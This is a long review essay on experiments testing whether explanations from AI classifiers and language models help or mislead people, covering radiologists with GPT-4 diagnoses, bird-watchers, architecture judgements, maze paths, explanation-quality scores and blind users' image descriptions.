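Another medical study seems to contradict the low score for sentences among physicians. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each. Each case had a patient description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. This task is broader than image classification because both the diagnosis and its explanation could draw on the patient's history.

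GPT-4 produced both the diagnoses and the explanations. One group of radiologists worked alone. The others received a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, three times the length of the brief answers.

Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more than those with the brief answer, and 9.7 points more than those with the list. Neither the brief answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations helped the radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

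However, the groups did not receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the 20 cases when it explained step by step and in 75%, one case fewer, when it gave a brief answer. When it listed five diagnoses, the top one was right in 65% of the cases, and the list included the right one in 80%. Radiologists accepted about nine in ten right diagnoses, so the one extra right diagnosis could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage in average accuracy that step-by-step explanations had over brief answers.

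The researchers dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the step-by-step explanations still led to higher accuracy than the brief answers (p = 0.016). Second, they compared only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer, and the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect.

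This null result doesn't rule out a benefit. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and scores this close to 100% left little room for improvement. The subset can also have included few wrong diagnoses, so the comparison leaves out most situations where an explanation might expose a mistake. But the evidence for a benefit depends on a statistical adjustment, and the clearest like-for-like comparison doesn't confirm it.

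The adherence figures are more direct evidence of whether explanations help experts catch errors. They show how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, broken down by whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. For the list of diagnoses, only a match with the top one counts.

| GPT-4's output | Brief answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
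| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it about as often with the step-by-step explanation as with the brief answer, so the explanation did not visibly help them reject mistakes. They accepted more correct diagnoses with the step-by-step explanation, mainly when the explanation itself was wrong. The step-by-step explanation looks much safer than the list, mostly because the list performed so badly.

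The results for the list also suggest that expertise doesn't reliably protect users from being misled. These radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, yet they followed a wrong top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when it came with four alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes people less likely to think of a sixth. The cases with a wrong top diagnosis differed between formats, and some may have been harder than others, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that the form of an explanation can mislead specialists.

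In the paper's example of a step-by-step explanation, GPT-4 named the disease first and then listed the findings that supported it. That order doesn't match what He and colleagues call a rationale, which comes before the answer, even though the term "step-by-step" suggests one.

The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, even though their decisions differed.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues found no significant disadvantage of sentences for physicians, and Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage in the matched cases. The explanations also served different purposes. The primary care physicians read reasons for another program's label, based on one photograph. The radiologists read how the symptoms, history and images fitted together, and could compare this with the case description in front of them.

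### Do experts check the explanation?

According to Xu, the groups differ because experts compare an explanation with what they already know. For a less experienced user, Xu told Columbia DBMI, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". For example, a lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border learns a reason to worry, but can't judge how much weight to give it without knowing, as a dermatologist does, how many harmless moles have one too.

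This is plausible, and the results for lay people fit it well. The comparison with physicians is much weaker evidence, because the two groups had different tasks, classifiers and prompts, and no group did both tasks. Lay people chose between two labels and were right about 70% of the time on their own, while physicians chose among hundreds of diseases and were right about 12% of the time. GPT-4V was prompted to write for a lay reader in one case and for a doctor with basic knowledge of dermatology in the other, and only the first prompt mentioned the ABCDE rule.

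The medical students did the same task as the physicians, with the same aids. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). Both differences are in the direction expected from Xu's explanation, and task difficulty can't account for them.

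But the flaw in the definition of deference is a particular problem here. Students who know less will miss more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, even if they ignore its advice, so they will count as deferential more often. The adjustment for self-reported knowledge may remove part of this bias, but probably not all. A better comparison would count how often students and physicians changed their diagnosis to the classifier's wrong one.

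Columbia DBMI says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint's figures don't show such a steady trend. The deferential share was 16.4 points lower among people with 10 to 20 years of experience than among those with 1 to 3 years. It was only 4.0 points lower among those with 5 to 10 years and 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20, and neither of these differences was significant.

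A habit of questioning the first answer that comes to mind may also protect people from deferring to a fluent explanation, whatever they know about skin. Participants answered three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 40 days, and participants had to say when it covered half (after 39 days, not 20). Physicians and students who did better on these puzzles were less often deferential, and this was one of the clearest links in the analysis (p < 0.001).

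If experts check explanations, they should follow advice more often when its explanation is correct than when it is wrong. The radiologists did not do this with step-by-step explanations. They accepted 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was also correct and 94.0% when it was wrong. Among the primary care physicians, too, explanations had similar effects whether dermatologists had rated them good or poor. Perhaps these doctors judged the diagnosis against the case and paid little attention to the explanation. That would protect them from persuasive explanations, but it would also mean that explanations were of little use to them.

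Dermatologists are a better comparison for the lay people, because distinguishing melanomas from nevi is part of their work. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) introduced a system for this task that explains its predictions in text and marks the relevant regions of the image. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses with this system than with a conventional classifier, and they trusted it more. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with predictions and explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

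The dermatologists' average gain of 2.8 points is almost the same as the 2.9 points that lay people gained from seeing sentences rather than the bare prediction. The lay people improved by following the classifier more often, including when it was wrong. The dermatologists may instead have judged its advice better, but we can't tell from overall accuracy alone.

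## What happens when the explanation itself is wrong?

A classifier may correctly name a Cerulean Warbler while the sentence next to the label says the bird has a grey head, which the species doesn't have. The effect of such a mistake depends largely on whether the user can recognize it. In one experiment, pictures that didn't fit the label helped experienced bird-watchers resist wrong predictions, but they also made people less likely to accept correct ones. False sentences had less effect on decisions, but some evidence suggests they leave people with a poorer understanding of the subject.

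### Four combinations

Morrison and colleagues combined right and wrong predictions with right and wrong explanations in their bird identification study. They counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the predicted species, even when the bird was a different species. In the chest X-ray study, by contrast, radiologists judged whether the explanation was correct for the image. "Matching" and "mismatched" are clearer terms for the explanations in the bird study, because an explanation that matches a wrong prediction may be false of the bird in the photograph. The table shows an example of each combination. The albatross example reuses the walker's misidentified grebe, and the other three birds come from the study.

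| | Matching explanation | Mismatched explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | A Magnolia Warbler with a yellow belly, black stripes on its breast and a grey head | A Cerulean Warbler with a grey head, which the species lacks |
| **Prediction wrong** | A grebe labelled Laysan Albatross "because it has a white neck and a yellow beak" | A bird labelled Yellow-billed Cuckoo and described with a black wing, which cuckoos of this species lack |

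The researchers checked the sentences against an online field guide. They did not test whether the classifier had used the features, so a matching sentence could still be unfaithful.

Half of the participants saw pictures instead of sentences. A program retrieved the three training photographs whose features were most similar to the bird's, regardless of species. The pictures matched if all three showed the predicted species, and the researchers used them as mismatched explanations only if at least two showed a different one. For example, the program retrieved a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart for a correctly labelled Nashville Warbler. Participants did not see the species names of these pictures.

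An explanation that doesn't match the classifier's prediction can be more helpful than one that does. When the classifier mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, all three pictures in the explanation showed Tennessee Warblers. The explanation counts as wrong because the pictures don't match the predicted label, but they show the correct species.

### What bird-watchers did with them

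The 136 participants came mostly from birding and conservation groups and from an online panel. A six-bird test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person then identified 12 birds, three for each of the four combinations. They answered first alone, then again after seeing the prediction and the explanation. The sentences came from a version of the generator by Hendricks and colleagues.

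| Group | Right answers alone | Right answers with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with sentences | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts with pictures | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts with sentences | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts with pictures | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The researchers chose the birds so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them. With its help, the experts did better than either they or the classifier did alone. But the classifier was right on 86% of the 1,864 photographs the researchers started from, and the experiment can't show whether the experts would have improved on that.

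When the explanations matched, non-experts scored 48.8% with sentences and 49.3% with pictures, close to the classifier's 50%. With mismatched explanations, they fell to 42.9% and 36.7%. The loss was about twice as large with pictures, which makes sense because those mismatches are easier to notice. Someone who can't identify a Nashville Warbler can still see that three differently coloured birds don't look like it, but wouldn't know that a Cerulean Warbler shouldn't have a grey head.

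The pictures influenced the experts most when the prediction was wrong. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer in 57% of cases with mismatched pictures, but in only 29% with matching ones. Seeing three similar birds of the predicted species evidently made the wrong label convincing. The difference between matching and mismatched sentences was not significant.

### Deception of Reliance

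To express such effects in one number, Morrison and colleagues built on the two reliance ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, RAIR (for right advice) and RSR (for wrong advice). They calculated both ratios separately for correct explanations (C) and incorrect ones (I) and took the differences:

$$\text{DoR}_{\text{RAIR}} = \text{RAIR}_C - \text{RAIR}_I, \qquad \text{DoR}_{\text{RSR}} = \text{RSR}_C - \text{RSR}_I$$

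The overall Deception of Reliance is the distance between the two pairs of ratios:

$$\text{DoR} = \sqrt{\text{DoR}_{\text{RAIR}}^2 + \text{DoR}_{\text{RSR}}^2}$$

For experts with pictures, RAIR was 0.16 higher and RSR was 0.28 lower (0.29 versus 0.57) with matching explanations. Their overall score is therefore √(0.16² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.32. The score was 0.26 for non-experts with pictures, 0.11 for experts with sentences and 0.06 for non-experts with sentences.

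The name "deception" is misleading because squaring the differences removes their signs, so harms and benefits both raise the score. When the pictures didn't match, the experts rejected more correct advice, which is a harm, but also more incorrect advice, which is a benefit. The score measures how much people's decisions depend on whether the explanation fits the label, and someone who never looks at explanations would get the best possible score, zero.

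Which effect matters more depends on the classifier. If *p* is the share of the relevant disagreements in which the classifier is right, the experts made more correct decisions with mismatched pictures than with matching ones when

$$0.28\,(1-p) > 0.16\,p$$

which is the case when *p* is below about 64%. (The difference of 0.16 is itself uncertain, with a p-value of 0.10.)

The study also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from its figures whether the matching pictures misled the experts or the mismatched ones warned them. In the second case, matching pictures would have done no harm compared with the label alone.

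The non-experts' scores provide little evidence about wrong predictions. Non-experts with sentences gave 21 right first answers out of 336, and those with pictures gave 25 out of 300. Only the right answers for birds that the classifier got wrong count towards RSR, and the researchers had to split these between matching and mismatched explanations. If the non-experts did equally well on all the birds, each ratio is based on five or six answers.

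Morrison and colleagues conclude that similar pictures are more deceptive than sentences, but they rightly warn readers not to compare the two directly. A mismatched sentence might contain one false detail among several true ones, whereas at least two of the three mismatched pictures showed another species, so the pictures may have had more influence because they were more wrong.

### Does it matter how certain the sentence sounds?

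A false reason might do more damage if it is worded confidently. Morrison and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Calisto and others varied how assertively an AI system explained its mammogram classifications to radiologists. The tone affected the radiologists' trust, and they were more likely to follow advice given in their own style of communication. Calisto and others recommended adapting the tone to the user's expertise. But they did not collect diagnoses before showing the advice, so they couldn't measure how often an assertive explanation led a radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis.

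Morrison and colleagues tested the effect of tone using bird images. A third of their explanations contained words such as "definitely" and "clearly", a third contained "might be" or "appears to be", and the rest were neutral. When the explanation was a picture, this wording appeared in an accompanying sentence. Tone had no significant effect on either reliance ratio, with sentences or pictures, and it did not change the effect of a mismatched explanation.

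Tone could still matter. Each person saw only four explanations in each tone, two for right predictions and two for wrong ones, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also assigned the tone without regard to the classifier's confidence, so "definitely" was no sign that the label was right, and participants had good reason to ignore it.

When asked which tone they preferred for the explanations and when, 31 of the 136 participants wanted it to follow the AI's confidence, while ten wanted it to depend on their own confidence or knowledge. Others preferred cautious wording for birds that are hard to tell apart, or for generic descriptions such as "brown wings". One participant complained that assertive explanations of wrong identifications "would mislead users". If an app adjusted its tone in these ways, users might start to rely on the tone, but the experiment did not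 test this.

### Verbal and visual thinkers

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) examined whether the effect of a wrong explanation depends on how people prefer to take in information. Like the 2024 paper, theirs reports on 136 people who identified 12 birds, and the numbers of experts and non-experts, test scores, accuracy and Deception of Reliance values are also the same. The two papers evidently analyse the same experiment, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

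Spitzer and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort participants into verbal thinkers, visual thinkers, both or neither. Among people who saw sentences, verbal thinkers were right 63.5% of the time when the sentences matched and 51.0% when they didn't. Visual thinkers were right 50.0% and 44.0% of the time. The researchers suggest that verbal thinkers rely more on text and therefore lose more accuracy when it is wrong.

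However, verbal thinkers also lost the most accuracy when the pictures were wrong, which this explanation would not predict. The groups were also small. The percentages are consistent with only 16 verbal thinkers among those who saw sentences, each judging six birds with matching sentences and six with mismatched ones. The loss of 12.5 percentage points would then amount to 12 answers. The paper also reports that, with matching sentences, accuracy was 60.7% for verbal experts and 50% for verbal non-experts, which is inconsistent with 63.5% for the two groups together.

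The researchers tested 18 hypotheses and treated p-values below 0.1 as significant, so some of their findings may be due to chance. They also acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether thinking styles are a sound concept. The paper is therefore a weak basis for giving sentences to verbal users and pictures to visual users.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A false explanation of a correct label could also teach people something false. Suppose an app correctly identifies the walker's grebe but gives a reason that applies to a different species. The walker rightly accepts the label, but may then use the false reason to identify the next bird without the app.

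Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 online participants in the United States, who sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. After reading a description of the three styles, participants classified six buildings alone, 12 with whatever help their group received, and another six alone. GPT-4o provided the label and an explanation of up to three sentences. The researchers used only correct labels.

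The false explanations cited features that participants could see in the photograph but that belonged to the wrong style. For example, an explanation might attribute the label Art Nouveau to straight, geometric lines, which are more typical of Art Deco. A user who checked the photograph would find the lines and have no reason to doubt the explanation.

The table shows the results for the four groups of 40 participants. The last column shows how well participants described the three styles at the end. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two people. The figures for the first test are derived from the gains the paper reports.

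| Help with the 12 buildings | Right before | Right with help | Right afterwards | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and false explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who saw false explanations followed the advice almost as often as those who saw only the label (86.0% versus 87.9%, not a significant difference). Because the advice was always right, the "with help" column measures both accuracy and agreement with the AI, and neither gave much indication that the explanations were false. RAIR would even count it as a success if someone switched to the right label because of a false reason. False explanations did lead to significantly fewer right answers than correct explanations.

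Compared with seeing only labels, reading false explanations most clearly harmed participants' descriptions, which scored 7.8 points lower (p = 0.046). Participants may have adopted some of the false reasons, or the explanations may have confused them without convincing them. The scores don't show whether people repeated the particular features GPT-4o had named. Participants found the task somewhat more demanding with false explanations than with correct ones or none.

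The evidence that people classified buildings worse after seeing false explanations is much weaker than Spitzer and colleagues suggest in their summary. In the final test, people who had seen false explanations were right 63.3% of the time and people who had seen correct ones 72.5%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.085). The group with correct explanations had also been 6.7 points ahead before the AI gave any help. People with false explanations improved by about 11 points and people with correct ones by about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

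People probably improved despite the false explanations because they saw 12 correctly labelled buildings and could reopen the descriptions of the styles at any time. Those who saw only labels improved by the same 14 points as those who saw correct explanations, so the explanations seem to have added little to what people learned from the labels.

Spitzer and colleagues also emphasise that accuracy dropped sharply when the AI's help ended, and most of all after false explanations. But the drop after false explanations (22.7 points) was almost the same as the drop after labels alone (22.5 points). Neither drop shows that people had lost any knowledge, because they would make more mistakes once they could no longer copy an AI that was always right.

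The whole experiment took about 15 minutes. Longer use might do more damage, because a user who saw the same false reason every week could learn it thoroughly. But all the explanations in this group were false, while a real system would also give correct ones, which might contradict the false ones.

### How wrong can an explanation be?

The experiments with birds and buildings compared right explanations with wrong ones, but explanations can also be partly right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports an experiment with four levels of correctness, the paper's term for faithfulness. The task used neither images nor sentences, which kept people from relying on what they already knew.

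The 200 participants saw artificial curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The AI chose class A if the curve contained a particular peak and class B if it contained a particular valley, but random ups and downs of a similar size made this feature hard to find. A heat map marked its location. For one group the heat map covered the feature exactly, while for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area lay on the feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then judged 20 more without it.

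| Overlap with the true feature | AI's answers predicted correctly | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the heat map was almost useless once 30% of it was in the wrong place. Shifting it further made no meaningful difference. It is unclear whether a 15% shift does any harm. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost 15 points to a small gain.

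The averages also hide a split between participants. With a perfect map, some predicted the AI very well and others did little better than guessing. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody got more than 75% right. So a less faithful map mainly reduced how many people worked out the rule. Some people who predicted well still named the wrong feature when asked what the AI used.

Users' ratings of the explanations were related to how well those users predicted the AI's behavior only when the map was perfect. When the map was less faithful, users who felt they understood the AI did not necessarily understand it better than other users.

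These percentages don't carry over to sentences. A heat map that has moved slightly still covers most of the right place, and a viewer may find the peak next to it. A sentence that says "beak" instead of "eye" directs the reader to the wrong part of the bird. But the experiment shows that faithfulness can matter a great deal when people have only the explanation to go on. The bird-watchers and the people judging buildings could also look for themselves, and the people judging buildings had a written guide.

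### When a visible mistake is useful

A mistake in an explanation can only warn users if they notice it. The false sentences about buildings were designed to keep users from noticing the mistake, because every feature they named was in the photograph. The mismatch in the bird pictures was easier to notice, at least for experts.

Noticing the mistake helps only if mistakes are more common next to wrong predictions than next to right ones. In the bird study they were equally common, so a mismatch was no evidence that the label was wrong, and people who rejected right labels because of odd pictures were misled. In ordinary use a mismatch may be a better clue. Suppose a classifier is right 86% of the time, and mismatched pictures appear next to 10% of its right labels and 50% of its wrong ones. A mismatch then lowers the chance that the label is right from 86% to about 55%. A user would be wise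 to look again, but not to reject the label automatically.

The pictures had a further advantage when the prediction was wrong, because they could show the bird's true species. According to Morrison and colleagues, mismatched pictures were inconsistent in 90% of cases when the prediction was right but only 40% when it was wrong. In many of the other wrong cases, the pictures may have shown three birds of the true species, as with the Tennessee Warblers. This would help explain why the experts kept their right answers so much more often.

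The available evidence suggests that sentences are worse than visual explanations at exposing wrong predictions. Mismatched sentences had no significant effect on how often the bird-watchers resisted wrong advice, and the clinicians in the chest X-ray study also reacted less to poor sentences than to poor heat maps. A plausible reason, given in *Imperfections of XAI*, is that people can see at a glance that pictures differ from the bird or from each other, while a subtly wrong sentence may not look wrong.

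But the form of the explanation is only part of the reason. In the bird study, the pictures could contradict the label because the program chose them without using the label, while the sentence generator wrote sentences to fit it. Nguyen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues showed participants only pictures from the predicted class, which removes this kind of contradiction.

Some sentences are still visibly wrong, like the one that described a Cliff Swallow, mislabelled as a Painted Bunting, as having a red belly and a blue head. The phrase-critic, which Hendricks and colleagues added later, would favour a sentence without these colours and so remove a sign that the label is wrong.

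## What reduces over-reliance on explanations in words?

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the classifier's mistakes easy to see, but sentences about images often don't. Showing a score for the explanation's quality reduced over-reliance in an experiment, but the participants could not see the image. Other remedies have had mixed results or have only been proposed.

A remedy for over-reliance also has to let users keep accepting correct advice. A warning that made users reject half of the advice they would otherwise accept, whether right or wrong, would halve over-reliance, but it would also halve the amount of correct advice they accept.

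### Checking has to be cheaper than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. An explanation can change this decision only if it makes checking easier. In their view, many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took as much work as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal saves little effort by checking an AI's estimate for each ingredient.

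In one experiment, online participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could catch the mistake by tracing the path.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It also raised overall accuracy in those mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more advice. It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help at 25 by 25.

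Another group received the path in words next to the maze, as a list such as "left, left, up, right, down". The list described the same route as the highlighted path, but the reader had to trace every step. In medium and large mazes, this group accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation.

In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit, though each was given only about three. The result shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but the method is hard to use in a product, because a program that can detect its own error could correct the answer instead of colouring the path.

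In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance also fell when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The same calculation suggests that people have less reason to check a more accurate classifier. With errors in 5% of cases, checking would be worth 2.5 cents at the higher rate.

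### When is a sentence cheap to check?

The maze results don't show that sentences are always harder to check than pictures, because a list of turns is an unusually bad use of words. When an explanation mentions a bird's red eye, a bird-watcher can look for it in a second.

But a sentence about an image also has to name a feature that settles which label is right. A path through a wall is certainly wrong, but a white neck, which a user can confirm at once, fits both the grebe and the albatross. An explanation that is easy to check can therefore make a wrong label more convincing.

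Other explanations save users little effort in checking the classifier's answer. For a lay person, deciding whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter is nearly as hard as judging the mole itself. Someone who can't see the image can only judge whether the explanation sounds plausible.

### Scoring the explanation

He and colleagues designed two scores to accompany a multimodal model's explanation for people in this last position. In one example, the model had to classify the time of day in a photograph as morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It wrongly answered noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak.

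The first score, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation agrees with the image. GPT-4o turns the visual details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions and answers them from the image. The score is the share of details it confirms:

$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation and rewrites each answer as a statement. Another model then estimates the probability that the explanation implies each statement. If $a_0$ is the chosen answer and the $a_j$ are all the possible answers, the score is

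$$S_{\text{C}} = \frac{P(\text{explanation implies } a_0)}{\sum_j P(\text{explanation implies } a_j)}$$

In the example, GPT-4o confirmed half of the details, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also implied "afternoon" with 0.72, so contrastiveness was only 0.57. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of about 0.29.

The automatic checks were fairly reliable. Three experts found that about 95% of the generated questions fitted the explanation and image, and that about 95% of GPT-4o's answers were right. Contrastiveness is harder to judge, and two experts agreed only moderately with the program and with each other.

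### Judging answers without the image

He and colleagues then had people judge answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small multimodal model. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. Each person judged ten answers, five of them wrong. For each version of the display, 30 people judged answers to questions about everyday photographs, and another 30 judged answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs.

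On the everyday photographs, adding the combined score to the explanation had three effects:

- people judged 11.1 percentage points more of the answers correctly;
- they believed 15.4 points fewer of the wrong answers;
- they rejected 5.3 points fewer of the right answers.

The score therefore did not reduce over-reliance by making people reject everything. It did better than a random number shown in the same way, so the presence of a score alone can't explain the result. On the blind users' questions, the scores also improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance.

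These figures leave out the "unsure" responses, so a score that made people avoid the hard cases could raise accuracy without improving their judgement. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because in a supplementary study where participants saw the answer, then the explanation, then the scores, they were unsure less often at each stage and their accuracy rose.

People seem to have used the combined score much as they would any confidence score. The results hardly changed when the researchers relabelled it "AI confidence" or gave it the name of one of the two separate scores. How well the scores matched the model's real accuracy mattered more, and accounted for about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy between types of score.

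He and colleagues tested by computer whether the classifier's own confidence would work as well as the combined score. On the everyday photographs, LLaVA's confidence had a calibration error of 0.046, against 0.164 for the combined score, although the combined score differed more between right and wrong answers. On harder questions from many academic subjects, LLaVA's confidence did much worse, with an error of 0.356 against 0.144. But participants never saw the model's confidence, so the user study can't show that scoring the explanation is better than displaying the percentage that most image classifiers already produce.

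The researchers also tried replacing each number with text. A list of the details that GPT-4o had and had not confirmed led to better judgements than the visual fidelity number. But a description of the answers that the explanation failed to rule out led to worse judgements than the contrastiveness number.

### Would the scores help people who can see the image?

He et al. did not test this. A walker who can see the bird can already check most of what visual fidelity measures. The score might still help with details that take training to recognise, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray, if the checking model recognises them reliably.

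High visual fidelity could even do harm. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, explanations that described real signs but supported the wrong diagnosis misled clinicians. Many of these explanations would score highly on visual fidelity, which would make them look more trustworthy.

Contrastiveness is more promising for such cases. Suppose the app labels the grebe an albatross because it has a white neck and a yellow beak. Both details are in the photograph, so visual fidelity is 1. If they fit the two birds equally well, contrastiveness is 0.5, and the walker can see from this score that the reasons don't favor either bird. But this only works if the model that computes the score has learned what both birds look like.

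### Blind users

The scores are more obviously useful to blind people, who often can't check a description themselves. But He and colleagues tested the scores on crowd workers who weren't shown the image, and left extensive testing with blind people to future work. A blind person may know things these workers didn't, such as which room the photograph shows or what the object feels like.

The scores were also less informative on blind users' photographs. The combined score was on average 0.17 higher for LLaVA's right answers than for its wrong ones, but for GPT-4o it was 0.08 lower. The answer key was part of the problem, since 12 of 20 highly scored GPT-4o answers marked wrong were acceptable. One was "downtown Toronto", where the answer in the key was something like "tall buildings".

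Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested 15 blind and low-vision people with image descriptions rather than explanations of a label. Participants looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. For each image, they received one description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a summary of where those nine agreed and disagreed. The table gives the totals over 45 trials for each format.

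| | One description | List of nine | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

In the paper's main result, people flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summary as with one description. That count includes wrong flags and matters of opinion. But in the first two rows of the table, about 22% of flags were wrong with one description and 13% with the summary, so people did not merely become suspicious of everything.

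However, nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more errors, so the totals don't show what share of the errors people caught. When participants used the summary, inconsistency was the reason for 94% of their flags. If all the models made the same mistake, the summary would list it as an agreement.

### Showing how the parts of the advice agree

Agreement can mislead people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and technical specifications. Half saw only the overall advice. The other half also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some people in each half also received explanations in sentences.

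The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two parts agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right.

| | Overall advice only | Parts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts agreed** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Parts disagreed** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
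| Wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants took agreement as confirmation and ignored disagreement. Across all the cars, showing the parts led them to accept right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) and reject wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The share of correct decisions rose by 2.2 points, which was not significant, and the rise came from following advice that was usually right. Splitting the advice therefore increased over-reliance.

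Explanations in words did not solve the problem. Each one supported the conclusion drawn from its own source, and none accounted for why the photographs and specifications conflicted.

The experiment may understate the value of disagreement in ordinary use, where it could be a real sign of error. Participants also received no feedback that could teach them what disagreement meant. The researchers suggest, but did not test, showing the parts only when they disagree, telling users what the disagreement implies about reliability, and explaining the conflict itself. Showing the parts only when they disagree could also fail over time, because users might learn that their absence means agreement.

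### Doubts, counterarguments and marked regions

A classifier could express its doubts in words, but there is little evidence that this reduces over-reliance on image tasks. In the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, assertive or cautious wording made no significant difference, and the tone was unrelated to the classifier's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested explanations of a system's uncertainty on a text task. These explanations did not differ from explanations of the system's verdict in the ways the researchers had expected, and one participant found some of the AI's help "very contradictory".

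Radiologists in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) praised a model for stating its uncertainty and listing alternative diagnoses. They also wrote their reports faster with its reasoning. These results don't show whether the radiologists rejected more of the model's mistakes.

Better explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest images in which higher-quality explanations made readers reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more incorrect ones. Expertise protected readers against incorrect suggestions more than confidence did.

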